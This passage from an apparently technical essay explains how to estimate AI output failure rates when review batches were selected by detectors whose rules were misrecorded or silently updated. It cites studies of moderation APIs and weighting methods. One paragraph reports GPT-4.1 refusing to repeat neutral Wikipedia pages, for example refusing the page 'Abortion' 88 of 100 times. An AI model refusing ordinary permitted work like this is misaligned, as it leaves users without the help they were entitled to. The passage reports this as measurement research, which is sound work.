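The usual confidence interval doesn't reveal this bias. For the raw rate, it runs from 8.8% to 10.2%. With ten times as much data under the same rules, it would narrow to a range of 9.3% to 9.7%, and the true rate of 1% would be 73 standard errors from the raw rate instead of 23. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

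The developer also can't measure ρ from the pool, because it contains data only on reviewed outputs. Meng could calculate the polling error only because the election later revealed the true result.

### Crediting a batch to the wrong rule

Suppose the developer weights the outputs but gets one rule wrong. Detector B collected batch 2, but the log still lists detector A, perhaps because nobody updated a configuration file. Or the developer loses the settings for batch 1 and assumes that the current ones applied. The table shows the average combined estimate per 100,000 outputs in each case.

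| Group | Failures in the pool | Correct rules | Batch 2 credited to A | Batch 1 credited to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A high | 51 | 100 | 51 | 2,550 |
| Only B high | 153 | 300 | 7,650 | 153 |
| Neither high | 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All | 608 | 1,000 | 8,301 | 3,303 |

The first mistake gives an estimate of 8.3%, not much better than the 9.5% from ignoring the weights. The developer believes that A was in force throughout, so for outputs that only B scores high, they calculate D(x) as 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 instead of 51,000. With the estimate expressed per 100,000 outputs, each of the 153 failures in that group then gets a weight of 50 instead of 1.96.

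In general, the estimate for each kind of output is off by the ratio of the true D(x) to the one the developer used. With two streams of equal size and batch 2 credited to A, that ratio is

(π_A + π_B) / 2π_A = ½ (1 + π_B/π_A)

The ratio is 1 for outputs that are equally likely to be reviewed under both rules, so all the error comes from outputs on which the detectors disagree. The ratio is 25.5 for outputs that only B scores high and 0.51 for outputs that only A scores high.

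The ratio can't fall below one half, but it has no upper limit. If the random-review rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the ratio for outputs that only B scores high would be about 250. Undercounting in one group therefore can't offset overcounting in the other unless the overcounted group contains very few failures. The first mistake is worse than the second because B alone catches 300 failures per stream and A alone catches 100. The bias is largest when a developer has just deployed a much better detector and the log still names the old one.

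The mistake would be easier to notice if reviewers had read only flagged outputs. The 150 failures in batch 2 that only B scores high would then have had no chance of review under detector A, so their presence would contradict the log. Random review makes it possible, though very unlikely, that all 150 were found under A, so the calculation runs without an error.

A wrongly recorded threshold has the same effect. Take one period of the earlier moving-threshold example, with 500 failures above 0.7, 200 between 0.5 and 0.7, and 300 below 0.5. Suppose reviewers read half of the flagged outputs and 1% of the unflagged ones. If the threshold was 0.5 but was logged as 0.7, the 100 reviewed failures from the middle band get a weight of 100 instead of 2, and the estimate is 10,800 instead of 1,000. If the threshold was 0.7 but was logged as 0.5, the estimate is 804. A wrong review rate usually does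 less harm because it only rescales a group by the ratio of the two rates. For example, recording a 50% rate when reviewers read 25% of flagged outputs would halve the estimated number of flagged failures.

### How a few outputs can dominate

Meng notes that estimates weighted by one over the inclusion probability are extremely sensitive to errors in small probabilities, since a single small probability can produce a very large weight. With own-rule weights, a short gap in the records is enough to cause such errors.

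Suppose the log dates the switch from A to B too late, so the first tenth of period 2 is attributed to A. In that tenth, reviewers found about 15 failures that only B scores high. Each gets an own-rule weight of 100 instead of 2, which raises the estimate from 1,000 to 1,730. Those 15 failures make up 2.5% of the pooled failures but 43% of the estimated total.

This mistake barely changes the combined estimate. The developer believes that A's stream held 110,000 outputs and B's 90,000, so D(x) for outputs that only B scores high is 46,100 instead of 51,000, and the estimate is 1,023. The change is small because D(x) still includes B's high review rate. If the developer swapped the records of the two periods entirely, the combined estimate would still be 1,000 because the streams are equal in size, but the own-rule estimate would be 10,604.

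Combined weights work despite errors about when each rule applied, provided that the list of rules and the stream sizes are roughly right. They do not reduce the bias when a rule is missing from the list, as in the table, where both weightings give the same wrong answers.

The bias of 23 failures from the late date is small compared with a standard error of 106. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 11 but the bias would still be 23, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value less than half the time.

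### Detectors that changed without a usable record

The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service that scores how likely a comment is to seem toxic. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used it to re-score RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 web sentences for testing whether language models produce toxic text. The published scores were from before September 2020, and the new ones were from February 2023. The number of prompts (the opening parts of the sentences) that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

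RealToxicityPrompts used scores from the old version of the API to choose its sentences, taking 25,000 from each of four score ranges, so that version is part of the selection rule.

| Score range | Sentences when published | Sentences after re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

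Weighting this sample back to ordinary web text requires each sentence's chance of selection in 2020. Calculating that chance from the 2023 scores would use the wrong selection rule. Most web text is presumably not toxic, so a sentence in the lowest range had a much smaller chance of selection than one in the highest. The thousands of sentences that have since dropped to the lowest range would get weights that are far too large, like the failures that only B scores high.

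Pozzobon and colleagues also found changes over much shorter periods. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, had been running for about six months and had scored its 37 models at different times. When the researchers re-scored the stored outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its outputs were the same. The researchers found no announcement that would explain the size of the changes in another recent set of results, and Perspective API's maintainers had said that they could not notify users of every update. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to re-score outputs with it.

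Other services offer a detector under a fixed name, or *alias*, that points to whichever model is current, which makes it easy to lose track of the version. OpenAI's moderation guide uses the alias omni-moderation-latest in its examples. According to the guide, OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, and policies based on its scores may need recalibration. The selection rule for a batch recorded only as "omni-moderation-latest, threshold 0.5" may therefore be unknown.

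OpenAI publishes some of what a developer would need. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced the current family of models and explained that the new scores were calibrated to reflect the likelihood of each kind of harm, so a threshold of 0.5 may not mean the same before and after the change. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* names a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. The service's replies can also name the model. In a forum post, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, a request that specified no model received an answer from text-moderation-007, which OpenAI now lists as deprecated. That model did not flag a question about finding help with a murder. A developer who stored only the flag, and not the whole reply, would not know which version had made that decision.

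The detector behind an alias doesn't necessarily change often. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, sent 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week in the summer of 2025. They report that its behaviour stayed constant between public updates, although 92 pages (3%) got inconsistent results across the collection periods. They also tested an older, undated version, which they could place in July 2024 only because its results matched outputs saved from an earlier study.

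General-purpose language models were less stable in the same study. Dai and colleagues asked the models to repeat each page and counted refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no announcement. Each topic has only about ten pages, so a few pages can produce such a jump. To see whether a similar rise on abortion pages was chance, they sent some pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and never refused an unrelated control page. It also refused one page 75 times after refusing it in no earlier run. When developers use such a model as a detector, a single stored decision is therefore a poor record of its rule, even if they know the version.

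Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reviewed what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose about changes. They count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier or to request routing as a silent update, even if the main model stays the same. All nine offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each alias currently points to. DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often classifiers change.

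These cases concern detectors that someone else runs. A team that runs its own detector can store a version number with every score, but it has the same problem if it stores only the flags. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on checking the fairness of hosted models, notes that an old audit result doesn't show that the model has since changed. Likewise, a stored flag doesn't show which version of the detector produced it.

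## Recovering an unrecorded rule or limiting its effect

Suppose the developer in the two-detector example still has the settings for period 1 but has lost those for period 2. Their options for batch 2 depend on whether they kept the old detectors, the whole stream, or only the reviewed outputs.

### Reconstructing the rule from records and scores

Release dates, configuration history, reviewers' timesheets and dashboard counts of flagged outputs can often narrow an unrecorded rule to a few candidates. Re-scoring the batch with each candidate detector then helps choose between them.

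Recovering an unrecorded rule is easiest if reviewers read only flagged outputs. Batch 2 would then hold 2,000 outputs, all above detector B's threshold, but 1,500 of them would score below detector A's. The lowest score under B also shows where B's threshold was. If the 2,000 scores were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the lowest would be about 0.50025 on average. Since people tend to choose round numbers, the threshold would almost certainly be 0.5.

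Random review hides this edge, because 960 outputs in batch 2 came from below the threshold, some with scores near zero. The developer can instead count the reviewed outputs in narrow score bands and look for a jump. At the true threshold, the count rises about 50-fold, the ratio of the two review rates. Two smaller jumps suggest that someone moved the threshold during the period, and plotting the scores by date shows when.

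A candidate rule should also reproduce the size of the stream, which the sum of 1/π over the reviewed outputs estimates. For batch 2, B's rule gives 2,000 × 2 + 960 × 100 = 100,000, which matches the stream. A's rule gives 540 × 2 + 2,420 × 100 = 243,080, an error far larger than the 3,100 or so that chance alone would typically produce. This check would have shown that the log was wrong to credit batch 2 to detector A. It is much less sensitive to the review rate for flagged outputs. Assuming 25% instead of 50% gives 104,000, which is within the range of chance, but it doubles the estimated number of flagged failures. If a dashboard shows that B flagged 4,000 outputs in the period, the rate must be 50%, because reviewers read 2,000 of them.

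If a detector trained later on batch 2 has memorised the batch's failures, it can be mistaken for the detector that selected the batch. The 1,650 harmless outputs that B flagged in batch 2 are a better guide, because a detector trained on their labels would probably score most of them low.

Analysts also can't use scores to recover parts of the rule that didn't depend on scores. If reviewers added outputs that users had complained about, the low-scoring ones would look as if they had been randomly selected for review, and each would get an own-rule weight of 100. Fifteen such failures would add 1,500 to an estimate that should be 1,000.

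### Estimating the review rates from a stored stream

If the developer kept all the outputs from period 2 and knows which ones reviewers read, they can estimate the inclusion probabilities without identifying the rule. They fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that uses detector scores, topics and other recorded features to predict whether reviewers read an output. If the only feature is which of the example's four groups an output belongs to, the estimate for each group is the share that reviewers read (500 of 1,000, 40 of 4,000, 1,500 of 3,000 and 920 of 92,000), which equals the true rate.

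This costs almost no precision, which agrees with the theorem by Kallus and colleagues on estimated rules, although the estimate is then unbiased only in large samples. The method does require that selection depended only on the recorded features. Suppose detector B is gone and the developer has only A's scores. Reviewers read 540 of the 5,000 outputs that A scores high and 2,420 of the 95,000 that it scores low, so the estimate from batch 2 is

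201 × 5,000/540 + 152 × 95,000/2,420 ≈ 7,828

failures instead of 1,000. Among the outputs that A scores low, a failure had a 30% chance of review and an average output 2.5%, but the model gives both 2.5%. The stored stream can't reveal this mistake, because nobody knows which unreviewed outputs are failures. Batch 1 can, since its own-rule estimate is 1,000 with a standard error of 226.

A classifier that reads the full text might learn to imitate B from the pattern of reviews. It would have to be very accurate, because errors on outputs that B flagged can change the estimate a lot. If it wrongly assigned a 1% review rate to 5% of the failures that B had flagged, the combined estimate would rise by nearly 400.

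A developer who still has B and the stream, but suspects that complaints or something else influenced the selection, can draw a new sample under a recorded rule. Outputs that reviewers have already read keep their labels. With the old rates of 50% and 1%, reviewers would have to read about 1,950 more outputs, since they have already read half of the flagged ones.

### When only the reviewed outputs survive

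Often the developer deleted the unreviewed outputs. Medical researchers face the same problem with UK Biobank, a cohort of over 500,000 volunteers who differ from the general population in education, health and age. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (*An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, 2019) point out that nobody has individual data on the people who did not take part, so researchers can't estimate the weights from the cohort.

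A developer can at least draw a new random sample from current traffic. They mix it with batch 2 and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Let q(x) be the share of the stream that consists of outputs like x, and let n_r be the size of the new sample. Batch 2 contains about N q(x) π(x) such outputs and the sample about n_r q(x). The classifier estimates the ratio between these numbers, which is the odds that an output like x came from the batch. Since q(x) cancels,

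π(x) = odds(x) × n_r / N

A sample of 1,000 would contain about 30 outputs that only B scores high, and batch 2 contains 1,500 such outputs. The odds are therefore 1,500/30 = 50, so π is 50 × 1,000/100,000 = 0.5.

Nobody has to label the sample, so it can be large. A small sample would be imprecise, since only about ten outputs in 1,000 score high on both detectors, and with so few the estimated rate for that group would typically be off by about a third.

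The developer may not need a new sample, because batch 1 can stand in for a random sample of its stream if each output is weighted by the inverse of its known inclusion probability. Batch 1 contains just 30 outputs that only B scores high, so it represents that group roughly, but it was collected closer in time to batch 2 than a new sample would be.

Any change in traffic since period 2 looks like part of the selection rule. If the developer has updated the AI model, a classifier that uses the full text may pick up the old model's style and estimate that today's stream never produces outputs like those in batch 2. Clémençon, Laforgue and Vogel (2021), in *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning*, had a similar problem with collections of images, which hardly overlap when compared in full detail. They replaced each image with a short numerical summary that all the collections share.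 For AI outputs, the developer could compare only detector scores and topics. This would hide changes of style, but it may also hide something that the selection rule used.

### Rules of known shape and streams of unknown size

Sometimes the developer knows the detector and the threshold but not how many outputs the stream held or the exact review rates. They may know only that reviewers were 50 times as likely to read a flagged output as an unflagged one. These relative rates are the *shape* of rule s, written ωₛ(x), which here is 1 for flagged outputs and 0.02 for the rest. Multiplying a shape by a constant makes no difference to what follows.

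Vardi (1985), in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, asked whether samples collected under several known rules can be combined to estimate the distribution they all came from. Let nₛ be the number of reviewed outputs in batch s and Wₛ the average of ωₛ(x) over the stream. In place of the combined weight's sum of stream sizes times inclusion probabilities, the method uses

D(x) = Σₜ nₜ ωₜ(x) / Wₜ

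The Wₜ are unknown, but weighting the pooled outputs by 1/D(x) gives an estimate of any stream average, including the Wₛ themselves. They must therefore satisfy

Wₛ = Σ ωₛ(x) / D(x) for every batch s

where the sum runs over all reviewed outputs in all batches. The equations are *self-consistent*, because the Wₛ on the left also appear in D(x) on the right. Multiplying every W by the same constant leaves the equations true, so S batches give only S − 1 unknowns. The estimated failure rate is Σ y(x)/D(x) divided by Σ 1/D(x), and the constant cancels there too.

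The developer can solve the equations by guessing the W's, computing the right-hand sides and using the results as the next guess until they stop changing. In the example, the developer starts with W_A = W_B, as if both rules reviewed the same share of the stream relative to their flagged rate. The ratio W_A/W_B then moves from 1 to 1.08, 1.12 and 1.14 and settles at the true ratio, 0.069/0.0592 = 1.166. D(x) then has the same proportions as before, 100,000 to 51,000 to 51,000 to 2,000, and the estimated failure rate is 1%.

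If the stream sizes and review rates are known, no equations need to be solved. With ωₛ = πₛ, batch s contains NₛWₛ outputs on average, so Nₛ can replace nₛ/Wₛ. D(x) then becomes Σₜ Nₜπₜ(x), the sum in the combined weight.

Gill, Vardi and Wellner (1988) proved in *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models* that the estimate converges to the truth and is efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller error in large samples. As with combined weights, the streams must have the same make-up.

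A team that kept only its 608 failures can still use the equations to estimate the mix of failures. The estimate is that 40% of failures score high on both detectors, 10% only on A, 30% only on B and 20% on neither, which gives the correct recall of 70% for B. To estimate the failure rate, the team also needs the harmless outputs it reviewed.

### Batches that overlap in a chain

The equations work because some outputs could have entered more than one batch, so the developer can compare the sizes of the streams' parts. If the example had no random review, the outputs that both detectors score high would make up a fifth of batch 1 (500 of 2,500) and a quarter of batch 2 (500 of 2,000). They are the same group in both streams, so A must flag 5/4 as many outputs as B. This ratio puts the flagged outputs from both periods on one scale, and their estimated failure rate is 10%, the same as with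 combined weights.

If two batches have no outputs in common, analysts can't estimate the relative sizes of the groups they represent from the data alone. Suppose reviewers read only cyberattack requests in one batch and only biology requests in another, and nobody knows the stream sizes. Clémençon and colleagues explain that a mixture of 10% of the first and 90% of the second fits the data exactly as well as 90% and 10%. A third batch that covered some of both topics would let analysts estimate the proportions.

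In general, the batches can be represented as points in a graph, with a line joining two points if some outputs could have entered both batches. The estimate is unique in large samples if the graph is connected, so two batches can be linked through others without overlapping directly. Vardi's exact condition for a given dataset uses arrows instead of lines. An arrow runs from batch i to batch j if batch j contains an output that rule i could have selected, and the condition holds if every batch can be reached from every other by following arrows. If the graph falls into separate pieces, the developer can still estimate the distribution within each piece, as Gill and Wellner note in an earlier report version of the 1988 paper.

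One batch with random review is enough to connect all the others, because random review could have selected any output. The accuracy of the connection depends on how many outputs were randomly reviewed. Gill and Wellner work through a case with samples from several separate strata and one random sample from the whole population. Only the random sample gives information about how large the strata are. If the developer's only link is a random sample of 1,000 outputs, about 40 of which B flags, the estimated share of outputs that B flags has a relative error of about 16%, however many thousands of flagged outputs reviewers read elsewhere. Reading more flagged outputs improves only the estimated failure rate among them.

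A small overlap is risky even when the condition holds. In Clémençon and colleagues' guarantees, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the amount of data, at a rate proportional to the square of the overlap. Halving the overlap therefore requires about four times as much data for the same guarantee.

### Training on batches with estimated stream sizes

Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, extended the method to training. They solved the same equations, scaled the weights 1/D(x) to add up to 1 and multiplied each example's loss by its weight. They proved that the trained model's excess error shrinks at the same rate as it would with an unbiased sample of the same size, apart from constant factors that depend on the overlap and the number of batches.

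One of their tests resembles combining a large batch chosen by a detector with a few randomly reviewed cases. The task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The training data combined 5,900 people with at least 12 years of education and 100 people drawn from the whole population. Logistic regression without the weights scored 16% below the weighted version. Training on the 100 random cases alone avoided the bias but left a random forest, which needs more data, with far too little to learn from. The weighted versions did well with both methods.

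Laforgue and Clémençon assumed that the developer knows each shape exactly, and they stress that no method can offer guarantees without some understanding of how the selection worked. Clémençon and colleagues later showed that similar guarantees hold when the shapes are approximate, as long as the errors shrink at least as fast as 1/√n.

### Bounds when only a range is known

The developer can calculate the range of possible answers even with little information about the rule. Suppose they know only that each inclusion probability in batch 2 was between 0.01 and 0.5. Each failure then represents between 2 and 100 outputs, so the 353 failures represent between 706 and 35,300 outputs.

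Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means*, developed this approach and illustrated it with needles from a syringe-exchange testing programme in New Haven. They divide the weighted total of the quantity by the sum of the weights, so they don't need the population size. Giving high values the largest weight and low values the smallest produces the largest possible average, and reversing the weights produces the smallest. For a severity score, the developer sorts the outputs by score and tries each point where the weights could switch.

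For a yes-or-no label there is only one place to switch. If the inclusion probabilities lie between a and b, dividing the raw batch's odds of failure by b/a gives the lower bound on the true odds, and multiplying by b/a gives the upper bound. In batch 2 the raw odds are 353 to 2,607 and b/a is 50, so the failure rate lies between 0.27% and 87%.

The interval is almost useless by itself, but other facts can narrow it. Tudball and colleagues allow the researcher to add what they know about the population, such as the response rate or the average of some characteristic. In the example:

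| What the developer knows about stream 2 | Possible failures per 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| Only the range of inclusion probabilities | 270 to 87,100 |
| Also that it held 100,000 outputs | 706 to 35,300 |
| Also that A would flag 5,000 of them | 706 to 19,522 |
| Also that B would flag 4,000 of them | 1,000 |

The last row is exact because 2,000 of the reviewed outputs score high on B and each has a weight of at least 2, so together they account for all 4,000. Each of them must therefore have a weight of exactly 2, and the other 960 must each have a weight of 100. Counts in real data would not match so neatly, so Tudball and colleagues loosen each constraint to allow for sampling error. They also provide confidence intervals, which Aronow and Lee's method lacks. They applied the method to the effect of education on income in UK Biobank and obtained informative bounds from relatively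 few constraints.

*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2018) narrows the interval by assuming that the quantity's distribution across the population is symmetric or *log-concave* (single-peaked, with tails that fall away quickly). These assumptions might suit a severity score, but they can't help with a label that is 1 for a few outputs and 0 for the rest.

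*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) suggests limiting the difference between the average of the sampled items and the average of the rest, without limiting individual probabilities. To judge which limits are plausible, it calculates how likely it was, before the sample was drawn, that the difference would stay within a given limit. A limit chosen this way for a random draw would be far too small for detector data. If 2,960 outputs were drawn at random, the difference would typically be about 0.2 percentage points, but in batch 2 it is 11 points.

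The middle of the range is also a poor estimate. The true figure of 1,000 lies near the bottom of 706 to 35,300 because B found nearly all of the batch's failures, and the failures it found have the smallest weights. The lower bound is more useful than the upper. Batch 1 alone gives a 95% interval of about 557 to 1,443 failures. If the streams had the same make-up and reviewers never read more than half of any kind of output, batch 2 rules out anything much below 700, or about 640 after allowing for chance.

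### Keeping the batch for predictions, or dropping it

An analyst can avoid relying on the lost rule by dropping batch 2, or by using it only to fit a model that predicts labels. In the second case, the analyst corrects the model's predictions using batch 1's labels and known inclusion probabilities, which gives an unbiased estimate whatever the lost rule was. The model should not use B's scores if B was trained on batch 1.

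The table compares the options, supposing their assumptions hold. The middle three treat reviews within each of the four groups as random and combine the groups' failure rates from both batches with the groups' estimated sizes.

| Use of batch 2 | Standard error, on 1,000 failures |
|---|---|
| Combined weights with the rule reconstructed | 106 |
| Review rates estimated from the stored stream | 105 |
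| Comparison with 10,000 new unlabelled outputs | 113 |
| Comparison with 1,000 new unlabelled outputs | 171 |
| Comparison with batch 1 | 120 |
| Predicted labels only | 219 |
| Dropped | 226 |

The standard error of 219 is for a predictor that has learned only each group's failure rate from batch 2. If a better predictor could pick out 600 outputs containing the 300 failures that only B scores high, the standard error would be about 190. Most of the batch's value for measurement is still lost, because the correction depends on the few failures that random review found in period 1.

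Using an uncertain rule can therefore be better than dropping the batch. Dropping it raises the variance from 11,184 to 51,000, so combined weights with a guessed rule have a smaller typical error as long as the bias is below about 200 failures. If reviewers really read 50% of flagged outputs in period 2 and the developer guesses 40%, the estimate is 1,117, and using the guess is better than dropping the batch. If the developer guesses 25%, the estimate is 1,421, and dropping the batch is better. In practice the developer doesn't know the size of the bias, so they would have to calculate the estimate under every rule they consider plausible and see how much it changes.

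Dropping a batch reduces precision much less when there are many batches. Losing one of ten similar batches raises the standard error by about 5%, which is probably preferable to a long search for old settings. Before dropping a batch, the developer should check that the others still cover every kind of output.
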